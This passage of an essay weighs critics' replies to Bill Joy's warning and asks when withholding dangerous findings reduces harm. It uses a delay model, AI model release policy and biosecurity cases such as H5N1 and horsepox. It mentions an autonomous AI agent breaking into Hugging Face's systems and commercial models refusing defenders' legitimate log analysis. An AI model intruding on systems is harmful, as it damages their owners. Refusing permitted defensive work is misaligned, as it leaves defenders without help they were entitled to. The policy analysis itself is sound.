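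Dertouzos's own alternative also depends on foresight. He advised people to stay vigilant and to stop "when danger is imminent". This assumes they will recognise the danger in time, but Joy had warned that the last step to a self-replicating machine might be small and sudden. Although Dertouzos was sceptical of forecasts, he wrote that he could see nothing on the research horizon that would make computers intelligent, and this prediction has aged badly.

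### Brakes without a ban

In mid-April 2000, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, disputed the assumption behind the replies so far, that technology will rush ahead unless somebody stops it. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision, arguing that he saw the technology clearly but not the governments, courts, markets and protesters around it. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, made the same point in his letter to *Wired*. "Of course there are brakes," he wrote, adding that he more often wondered where the gas pedals were.

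Their main example was nuclear power. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of the reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) recalled a Caltech physicist who in 1940 promised household supplies of uranium and cars powered by a reactor the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Technical problems, accidents, protests, regulation and worried neighbours had almost halted the American industry's growth, although the US government had not set out to relinquish nuclear power.

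Genetically modified crops had met similar resistance more quickly. Biotechnology companies looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years they faced boycotts in Asia, legal obstacles in Europe and protests in India. The maker of StarLink, a modified corn, had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with crops the corn had contaminated.

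Brown and Duguid thought that society would need new institutions to cope, as inventive as those that Americans founded in the early twentieth century. They considered delay and caution useful when speed was part of the problem. They also hoped that Joy would be a "self-unfulfilling" prophet, whose warning would lead people to prevent what he predicted. Their view is hard to test because, if no disaster happens, both they and Joy can credit society's response. Researchers can still check the narrower claim that markets, protest and regulation slow dangerous technologies without a ban.

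Nuclear history is ambiguous even on that point. The pressures that held back reactors did not stop several more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, which are the better comparison for what Joy feared. The pressures in these examples also work on things that have a fixed site or customers. Neighbours can block a reactor and shoppers can refuse modified corn, but they can do little about a journal paper or a file on a stranger's computer. An AI company has customers and regulators, so such pressures might delay its products, but they would do much less to stop people using a model they had already downloaded.

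Brown and Duguid made a separate argument about robots, which has failed. They wrote that the intelligence of robots was "profoundly hampered by their inability to learn in any significant way", and that without learning, machines would lack even simple common sense for a long time. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. In the 2001 version they added a survey of experts at a robotics conference at MIT. The experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, and their collective answer was zero.

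Today's AI systems get most of their ability from learning, and they converse and write software fluently. The argument now rests entirely on the point about social brakes, which doesn't depend on the point about robots. Those brakes would have to work on a technology that is advancing much faster than the two men expected.

### Censorship and open defence

Dyson's objection to censorship came out of a public debate with Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. Dyson had been asked to take an extreme libertarian position to make the debate interesting, so he may have put his case more starkly than he otherwise would have. He agreed that the dangers were real and came from knowledge itself. But Joy's list of first steps, published in *The Washington Post*, included putting dangerous knowledge under international control and no longer pursuing the most dangerous kinds, and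 Dyson opposed this as censorship of scientific inquiry.

Dyson answered with a speech that the poet John Milton addressed to the English Parliament in 1644, opposing a law that required printers to obtain a licence for each book. Milton admitted that books could do great harm, but he thought the state should watch them and act against them only after they had done damage, not stop them from appearing. He also argued that a censor who removes the matter of sin removes the matter of virtue too, which is Kurzweil's entanglement argument in religious language. Dyson suggested reading Milton with the word "experiment" in place of "book". He defended the comparison against the charge that it was too mild by pointing out that the wars of Milton's century were religious wars, so Parliament had reason to believe that dangerous books could cause deaths and irreversible harm.

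The analogy is weakest at the word "thereafter". Punishing an author after the event makes sense if the damage is limited and the authorities can find the culprit, but it is little use after a pandemic. Unlike a virus, a seditious book has to persuade its readers before anyone gets hurt, and opponents can print a reply. Dyson also replaced "book" with "experiment", which turned an argument about publication into one about research, although Milton's original fits a dangerous paper more closely.

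Dyson accepted some restraint in advance. He praised biologists for voluntarily halting gene-splicing experiments for ten months while they worked out safety rules, and for forbidding the most dangerous experiments outright. He objected to governments or international bodies imposing limits, but not to scientists setting their own. A researcher who chose to leave a recipe out of a paper would not violate his principle. By late 2003 Joy was telling *Wired* that scientists should police themselves, so the two men agreed more than their roles in Davos suggested.

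The argument that bears most directly on publication came from Pacotti, a writer of the computer game *Deus Ex*, whose plot involves a nanotechnological plague and a secretive world government. In *Are we doomed yet?*, published in Salon in March 2003, he accepted Joy's forecast that individuals would one day be able to trade knowledge of how to cause mass death, but he argued that secrecy would not help, for two reasons.

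Pacotti's first argument was that nobody can contain information. A fifteen-year-old Norwegian had written a program called DeCSS that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The film industry won a court order that barred a hacker magazine even from linking to copies, but the program kept spreading. Pacotti reasoned that if the authorities could not stop teenagers from copying films, they could not stop terrorists from copying a virus.

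DeCSS shows how hard it is to recall something already public, but researchers withhold a result to avoid having to recall it. Pacotti mentioned a more useful detail in passing, which is that the hackers were able to write the program because one company had protected its DVD player poorly. The industry had tried to keep a secret while selling it, in disguised form, to millions of customers. A laboratory that keeps a result on its own premises is in a better position. A company that sells access to an AI model is in between, because outsiders can study the model's answers even if they never see its weights.

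Pacotti's second reason was that open knowledge helps the defenders. If someone released a nanotechnological plague and the police had suppressed its design, only a few approved researchers could look for a cure, and millions might die waiting. If everyone had the design, anyone with the skill could help. He cited a precedent from 1988, when a student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. It shut down close to 10 percent of the machines on the internet. Scientists at MIT, Berkeley, Purdue and other universities worked together without orders and took the worm apart within 12 hours. Fifteen hours after the attack, Berkeley released a full repair for its version of Unix, whose development Joy had once led. Pacotti, then an undergraduate, came across a complete explanation of the worm, including its source code, on a public server. He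 believed that such openness had improved security around the world.

Brown and Duguid had made a related point in 2001. They argued that scientists in competing and cooperating laboratories constantly watch one another, which makes an accidental or deliberate release easier to trace and spreads the knowledge needed to counter it.

The worm is good evidence for sharing information after an attack, when the attacker already has the weapon and publishing the details mostly helps the victims, but it is not evidence for publishing a weapon that nobody has used. If Morris had first described his worm in a journal, administrators might have repaired their machines in time, or a more malicious reader might have released a worse version before they could. Which of these happens depends on how quickly defenders can act on a warning, and vaccine makers cannot act in anything close to 15 hours.

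Pacotti conceded that some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are easy to use in attack and nearly impossible to defend against, and that self-replicating weapons might be like this, "in which case we are doomed". He still wanted to spread the knowledge as widely as possible. But if defence is hopeless, spreading the knowledge adds attackers without protecting anyone, and delay is the only useful goal left. His conclusion follows only if defence has a fair chance of working, which More also had to assume.

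His political worry does not depend on that assumption. He feared that a state which rationed dangerous knowledge would create a privileged class allowed to have it, and would cut back public education so that everyone else remained safe to govern. Peter Trei, a software engineer at RSA Security, had similarly written to *Wired* that Joy's essay was "manna from heaven" for people who wanted tighter control over others. Tiered access does create such a class on a small scale. Whether that class grows depends on institutions, and Joy's proposals for guilds did little to resolve the question.

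### Six predictions

The replies make claims that later events can support or refute. In the plainest form that keeps their authors' meaning, they are:

1. Some capable group will ignore any agreed limit, and inspectors will not be able to catch it (More, Postrel and McGinnis). A dangerous line of work that every capable group gave up for decades would count against this.
2. Those who hold back will end up less safe than if they had gone ahead, because others will gain abilities that they lack (More). A country or field that stopped alone and suffered no harm from it would count against this.
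3. Limits on whole fields will fail or drive the work underground, while limits on narrow, specified things will hold at little cost (Kurzweil).
4. Markets, protest, regulation and technical difficulty will slow dangerous technologies without any ban (Brown and Duguid). A technology that reached dangerous uses on or ahead of Joy's schedule, despite public opposition, would count against this.
5. People who try to judge in advance which knowledge is harmful will usually get it wrong, holding back harmless findings and letting dangerous ones through (Dertouzos).
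6. Secret findings will soon get out, and while they stay secret they will hamper defenders more than attackers (Pacotti). A withheld result that stayed exclusive for years, while defenders who had access to it made good use of the time, would count against this.

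## When does withholding a finding reduce harm?

Withholding a dangerous finding reduces harm when it delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Joy's critics had firm views about which side secrecy would hurt, but few asked how long a secret would last or what defenders could do in the meantime. Later writers took up both questions, and simple arithmetic helps answer them.

### Information hazards

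Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. In a data hazard, the danger comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs only a general idea, such as Bostrom's example of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, because a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. He added that merely showing that something is possible can help others repeat it.

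He also described attention hazards, which can arise from information that is already public. An attacker has countless methods to choose from, so singling out the most potent ones saves the attacker a search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of al-Qaeda, which was prompted to start its own biological weapons programme by American concern about bioterrorism.

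The tiered access that Kurzweil and Joy wanted for the 1918 influenza genome suits a data hazard, because scientists can publish the insight and withhold the sequence. It helps little against an idea hazard, where the insight itself is dangerous. Their article also created an attention hazard by telling readers of a national newspaper that a file they could download was the design of a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire in this way, because an adversary who notices one may infer that the secret is valuable.

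Bostrom cited Joy's essay as a well-known argument for impeding some kinds of research, but did not endorse it. He also noted the opposing considerations that free inquiry has historically brought benefits and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He thought that perhaps the best reason for an uncompromising policy of openness was itself an information hazard, since people who see convenient exceptions to the norm of truthful reporting may stop respecting it.

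### What helps attackers and what helps defenders

Bostrom catalogued the hazards without weighing them against the benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing a finding helps people who would do harm more than people who would prevent it.

On the attacker's side, Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether he would get the knowledge anyway, through his own research or from other attackers, and whether he could use it. Publication makes little difference to a state laboratory that would soon find the result itself, or to someone too unskilled to apply it. It matters most to people in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Joy's extreme individuals belong in this zone only if knowledge is nearly all they lack, which he assumed and which is truer of some weapons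 than of others.

The zone also depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that had narrowly missed it, and working code helps less skilled ones.

Publishing a finding does not help defenders who would get the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. It helps other defenders only if an effective defence exists, if publication brings in more people to work on one, and if the defence can spread at a bearable cost. Software flaws meet these conditions well. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks meet the conditions much less well. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Nuclear weapons meet them even less well, because a blueprint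 for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

In a dispute over programs that generate text, researchers had borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing afterwards, thought computer security a poor guide because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and running it could mean monitoring ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count the other benefits of publishing, such as faster science.

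Their objection still applies to fraud and impersonation. AI models that find and exploit software flaws have since become a serious concern, but the objection applies less well to them because defenders can patch those flaws. Releasing such a model still differs from disclosing a flaw, because the model can go on finding others after defenders patch the first.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose a laboratory withholds a result that *n* other groups might find, each at a constant rate of *r* a year. If they work independently, their rates add up to *nr*, and the expected time until one of them finds it is 1/(*nr*) years.

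If, for illustration, *r* is 0.4 a year, a single group has about a one in three chance of finding the result within a year. Five such groups have a combined rate of 2 a year, so the expected delay is six months. If only one other group could do the work, the expected delay is two and a half years. Actual delays can vary widely around these averages. With five groups, there is a 15 percent chance that someone finds the result in the first month and a 14 percent chance that nobody has found it after a year.

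Now suppose the other groups hear about the result but don't learn its details. They know that their search can succeed, and if this doubles their rate, the six months become three. A laboratory that announces a breakthrough but keeps the method secret may therefore lose much of the delay it wanted.

Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". They would not accept as a reason to publish the common argument that withholding is pointless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. The model shows why the whole field's decision matters. If four of the five groups would also withhold the result, and can keep it safe, only the fifth can make it public, and the expected delay rises from six months to two and a half years. Max More was right that somebody may refuse to hold back, but in this example the others' restraint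 still adds two years to the delay, which is a better argument for Joy's science guilds than any he gave himself.

Theft and leaks add to the combined rate in the same way as rival discoverers. If the secret also leaks once a year on average, the delay falls only from six months to four with five rival groups, but from thirty months to less than nine with one. Good security therefore helps most when a laboratory is far ahead.

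### Whether defenders can use the time

Withholding a finding can delay attacks, which has some value even if nobody uses the extra time to build defenses. The delay is much more valuable if defenders are told privately and can finish their work before the secret gets out. If they finish at a rate of *m* per year and the secret gets out at a rate of *a* per year, the chance that they finish first is *m*/(*m* + *a*).

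For software, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, use an average of about 63 days to fix a flaw, so two months is a reasonable round figure. For a new pathogen, suppose that a vaccine takes five years on average. With the same rates of rediscovery as before, and no leaks, the chances that the defence comes first are:

| Defence needed | Five groups might rediscover the result | One group might |
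|---|---|---|
| Patch, two months on average | 75% | 94% |
| Vaccine, five years on average | 9% | 33% |

A private warning is usually enough to get a patch made. Relying on one to get a vaccine made is risky, even when others would be slow to rediscover the finding. But that doesn't make publishing the pathogen's recipe a better choice, because an attacker might need only months to use it, while the vaccine would still take years. Publication would have to speed up work on the vaccine a great deal to make up for that. It might, if progress depended on many laboratories that no private list would include. If a handful of companies and institutes can do the work, telling them privately gets most of the benefit.

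A long head start can also be nearly worthless. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives an example in which defenders take two years on average to put protection in place, while adversaries take three months to get an equivalent model. A year of exclusive access then has an 11 percent chance of producing a working defence in time, and unlimited exclusive access would barely raise that chance, to one in nine.

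Landolt and colleagues reached a more favourable view of head starts by treating an AI release as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. When both sides had the same model, attacks were about a quarter more frequent with the strongest model than with the weakest, and the defender was hardly better off. A better model speeds up the attacker too, but does not make customers install patches any faster. Giving the strongest model to the defender first cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. Keeping it from both sides gave the defender no advantage, so in this game a private warning helps the defender more than complete secrecy does.

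The best head start in their main case was 168 days, but that figure deserves little weight. It relies on estimates of how good each AI system was at each step, which came from one language model playing a panel of experts. The game also has a single defender who uses the new model at once, whereas real defenders include hospitals and volunteers who may not be on any list for early access. Still, giving defenders a head start has worked in practice. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release.

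### Where the model goes wrong

Discoveries are not independent, particularly when everyone uses the same tools. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Clemens Lang (2026) reported that several groups using language models had found the same flaws while these were still under embargo, the agreed period of silence in which developers prepare a patch. He was supporting Jacob Bachmeyer's advice on the list to treat any flaw found with a language model as "already publicly known", because someone else who asks a similar question will probably get a similar answer. A new AI model can raise every group's rate of discovery on the same day, which the formula does not allow for.

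Embargoes also break for other reasons. In May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim reported a serious flaw, later called Dirty Frag, in the Linux operating system under an embargo until 12 May. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, an unrelated third party broke the embargo on 7 May, before all the patches were ready. Five days matter little to a vaccine maker, but they can determine whether a software patch is ready in time.

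Rates of discovery also change over time. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, explains that several people are likely to have the same idea once it is close to existing knowledge, as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. A finding far ahead of its field may have a discovery rate near zero for years and then a high one. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, studied more than 40 million journal articles and found that multiple discovery was common but followed a long-tailed pattern that did not fit the Poisson model, the standard model of independent events occurring at a constant rate.

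A laboratory rarely knows how hard its result is for others to find. Suppose the five groups all have the same rate, which is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.1 a year. The average rate is still 0.4, but the expected delay is now more than a year, because the delay averages about three and a half months if the result is easy to find and two years if it is hard. A laboratory that plans for the average may greatly overestimate or underestimate the delay.

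Secrets may not leak at a constant rate either. Bostrom suggested that military secrets might leak faster as one country's lead grows, so that it could not stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. Trying to extend the lead would then mostly speed up both sides, which weakens More's case for having open societies develop technology faster.

### When secrecy holds up the wrong people

Commey makes the best recent case for openness, which is that restricting an AI model delays sophisticated attackers but may delay ordinary defenders longer. In Commey's analysis, both groups look for substitutes for the restricted model. A state or a criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, while a small organisation with a security problem may be able to do none of these. In the illustrative baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average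 to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43. After one year, the attackers have a 39 percent chance of still lacking one and the defenders a 50 percent chance. If both groups would find the restricted model equally useful, publishing it would help the defenders more.

Commey also describes an attack in which restrictions hindered the defender. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. The case shows that a defender may need a tool that no company can switch off, though it does not show that openness prevents attacks.

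In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until it fails. For years, fuzzers have been far better than people at finding some flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting AI models gains at most a few months, and that a policy that depends on restriction will fail badly when someone finds a cheaper way to train such models. They would rather make hospitals, power grids and other weak targets harder to attack.

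The case for publishing is strong when the likely attackers are sophisticated and weak when they are Joy's extreme individuals. Commey allows for opportunists who have almost no chance of finding a substitute and so gain nearly the full benefit of the model from its release. Lewis and colleagues made the same distinction in biology. They thought scientists could widely share easily discovered hazards if the likely attackers were few and highly skilled, because those attackers would probably know them already. They considered publicising even an easy discovery risky if the attackers were numerous and unskilled.

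Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent, giving defenders a head start before release in 31 percent, keeping access controlled in 18 percent, and releasing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Commey chose. As the ranges widened, controlled access came out best in anywhere from 8 to 32 percent of combinations. The results do show that a person could reasonably favor any of the four policies, depending on their assumptions. Nobody has yet measured how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, or how many attackers only a public release would enable.

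When the numbers are this uncertain, there is a case for waiting to publish. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, point out that a laboratory can still publish a withheld finding later, but publication cannot be undone. Waiting also delays outside researchers who might find faults or build defences, and they cannot recover the lost time.

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of matching any fixed level of AI ability falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip. She therefore rejects permanent restriction, but values the gap before a dangerous ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", because society can use that time to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise urge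 society to adapt in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, because control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Many of the preparations Toner suggests, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, require people to know what is coming but not to see the dangerous finding. It is therefore possible to warn the public and keep the details secret, but rival groups would also learn from the warning that their search can succeed. In the example with five groups, the warning would cut the time to prepare from six months to three.

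## What happened when biologists held back dangerous results?

Since 2005, biologists have tried several times to publish dangerous findings while keeping the details from the public. The biggest dispute was over H5N1, the bird flu that worried Fauci and Gerberding when they defended the release of the 1918 genome. Nobody knew whether this deadly virus could ever spread easily from person to person.

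### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two laboratories found evidence that it might. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu passes between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

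Fouchier had already described his result at a conference. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Rival groups therefore knew such a virus was possible before anyone decided what to withhold, and only the details could still be kept secret.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had endorsed publication of the 1918 genome six years earlier, reviewed both papers and in December 2011 voted unanimously against publishing either in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits to medicine and surveillance did not justify the risk of misuse. The board advised the journals to print the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It had no legal power over the journals, but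 NIH accepted the advice and both journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that scientists had no precedent for withholding submitted results from a publicly funded project.

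The board was asking for tiered access, almost exactly as Kurzweil and Joy had proposed in 2005, but no institution existed to decide who legitimately needed to know the details.

The plan lasted a little over three months. After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers. On 30 March the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

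NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the reversal and the minority's dissent. The majority thought the revised papers did not show how to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did, and that it could help someone cause harm in the near term. Both sides had read the same manuscript, questioned its author and heard a classified briefing.

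They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the mutations to help surveillance teams judge which wild strains were becoming dangerous, which was the argument Fauci and Gerberding had made in 2005. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu in time to stop it from spreading. If the minority was right, attackers could use the published results immediately, years before defenders could.

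The board reversed its position only partly because it had reassessed the danger. Ken Berns, a molecular geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to send the details to the people who needed them, "and no agency was willing to take it on". The majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding information that could protect their citizens, and would cooperate less on flu. Even the dissenters agreed that governments urgently needed a system for sharing sensitive findings with selected people.

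Pacotti had predicted that secrets would soon get out. The board abandoned the restriction before a leak or a rival discovery could end it, but rediscovery would probably not have taken long. Two laboratories had reached similar results within months of each other, using techniques that the board called well known, and the board expected others to attempt such experiments. Redaction might have delayed another flu laboratory by a year or two at most, although it could have delayed less skilled people for much longer.

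Dertouzos's doubts about judging dangers in advance hold up better, because the board had trouble judging even an immediate hazard. Its members changed their minds within four months, and then a third of them disagreed with the rest about what one paper would let a reader do.

### The research pause

In January 2012, while the board was deliberating, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a voluntary pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that they first promised 60 days, then extended the pause, and declared it over after a year. About ten months in, three leading researchers had called for work to resume, arguing that some countries had met the conditions for it and others were close.

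This was the kind of voluntary restraint that Dyson admired and that Joy had recommended to Reiss. It was narrow, and the scientists who knew the field best could agree on it quickly. It was also brief, and the people who imposed it wanted to resume the work themselves. It is therefore weak evidence that scientists can police themselves for long, particularly when a limit would end their research programmes.

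### A toxin withheld by its discoverers

The next case began with the scientists rather than a government panel. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and his colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported finding a new botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known. Doctors had antitoxins for the seven established types, the last discovered in 1970, but Arnon's team believed none of these antitoxins worked against the new toxin.

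The radio station KNKX (2014) reported that Arnon asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence, and that the editors agreed. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* says the omission was meant to prevent anyone from making the toxin in a laboratory before an antitoxin was ready. The journal intended to add the sequence afterwards.

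Fouchier, whose own paper had been part of the H5N1 dispute, asked why the team had not waited until then to publish anything. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, told the journalist Helen Branswell that the discovery was important enough for scientists to know about immediately. Hooper's choice makes sense if a warning helps doctors recognise new cases. For a toxin, the warning adds little risk, because a rival who learns that a new toxin exists still has to find a bacterium that makes it.

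That is also the main reason the sequence was easier to withhold than the H5N1 details. Another flu laboratory could repeat the ferret experiments, but botulism is rare, and another group could rediscover this toxin only by finding the same unusual strain. The discoverers had the sample, one journal had the papers, and both wanted to keep the sequence private. They had also said in advance what would end the restriction.

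The sequence stayed out of print for about fourteen months, until scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it in another journal in December 2014. ScienceBlog reported that apparently no published study had yet shown that an available antitoxin worked, although government scientists may have known more than they had published.

By then the reason for secrecy was disappearing. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tested the toxin and found that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile neutralised it. They had waited two years for the California department to send the strain, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014). Susan Maslanka of the CDC guessed that the California team had tested a weaker antitoxin, which the Defense Department had kept for possible use in soldiers.

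Withholding the sequence kept it from the public, but the researchers had overestimated the danger. Dertouzos would have expected such a mistake. The case also partly supports Pacotti, because the scientists best able to test the country's defences lacked what they needed. But the CDC was waiting for a bacterial strain, which no journal could have printed. Sending it promptly to one government laboratory would probably have settled the question without publishing anything. The case is more a warning about tiered access in which the upper tier is too small or too slow than an argument for giving everyone the sequence.

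### Horsepox

David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier, and they did not want to withhold the result. Horsepox is not known to be a serious threat to people, but critics objected that the work could guide someone who wanted to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated and which officially survives in only two laboratories. Evans's supporters replied that virologists already knew such a reconstruction was possible, and that the virus might lead to a safer smallpox vaccine.

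News of the experiment spread in 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after other journals had turned it down. The journal's committee on research with potential for misuse had decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

One journal's refusal does little to stop a paper if its authors can submit it to another. Suppose ten journals could publish a paper, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Biology has few prestigious journals, which helped in the H5N1 dispute because a panel in Washington could delay both papers by persuading two editors. This helps much less when authors care more about publishing than about where they publish. Anyone can also post a paper online without a journal.

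The H5N1 board had some influence because the American government had paid for the research. The horsepox team was outside the American rules for two reasons: it worked in another country, and its money came from a private company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals. This is close to Max More's prediction that somebody will go ahead whatever others decide. However, the team broke no agreement, because there was no international limit on recreating extinct viruses.

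### Deciding before the experiment

The H5N1 board had concluded that review should begin before a manuscript is finished. Once a manuscript is finished, the virus already exists, the authors expect to publish, and several people have seen the results. The US government adopted this view in March 2012, when it told its agencies to examine proposals involving any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if researchers expected the work to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible.

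A stricter framework for funding H5N1 research followed in February 2013. An agency could pay for work that made the virus transmissible in mammals only if such a virus could arise naturally, if no safer method would answer the same question, and if the researchers expected to share the results widely. The last condition was nearly the opposite of redaction, because a project whose results would have to stay secret no longer qualified for funding.

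In 2014 American federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. Epstein explains that these lapses led the government to pause funding that October for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause lasted until 2017. Editing a paper could not have prevented any of the accidents, and the government was now more worried about pathogens escaping from laboratories than about the publication of dangerous results.

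The current rule goes furthest. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set out the details on 20 July 2026. It bars federal money for research that is likely to have any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and reviving an extinct or eradicated agent, which would probably cover horsepox. An independent body must review proposals that come close to meeting these criteria. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

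This is relinquishment in Joy's sense, but the policy is much more lenient about publication. It invites journals to consider extra review of risky papers but does not require it, and ASPR, the health department's office for emergencies, says the government does not intend to impede researchers from publishing. Still, the definition of serious harm to society now includes "an information hazard", which is Bostrom's term.

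The limit may be broader than Kurzweil wanted. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy defines its categories broadly and will hinder the response to future outbreaks. For example, a vaccine researcher may need to find out how a virus evades immunity, but disrupting a useful immune response is one of the seven outcomes on the policy's list. The policy may not stop much research if reviewers interpret that list loosely, but a strict interpretation will test Kurzweil's claim that broad bans do harm.

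The government planned to begin applying the policy in mid-November 2026. Projects it had already suspended are to stay suspended until the agencies issue guidance and the review body is in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The prohibition does not cover private research, and according to a footnote in the policy, only a new law could do so. Designing a pathogen entirely on a computer is also mostly exempt, unless a country or organisation on a list of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology without cutting off its funding, although the administration had warned a year earlier that AI could help malicious people make pathogens.

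### Checking orders for DNA

Before a virus designed on a computer can infect anyone, someone has to turn the design into DNA. Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialised companies, which can check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. Joy wrote in 2000 that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new weapons. For engineered viruses this has so far been untrue, and biosecurity policy has relied increasingly on the difference between having a design and being able to make the virus.

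After scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private companies developed software in the mid-2000s to screen DNA orders for known dangerous sequences, and suppliers used it although no law required them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes screening as a series of reactions by companies and the federal government. Brown and Duguid had said that businesses and other institutions would find ways to slow a dangerous technology, and here some did. But screening raises a supplier's costs, so competition discourages it.

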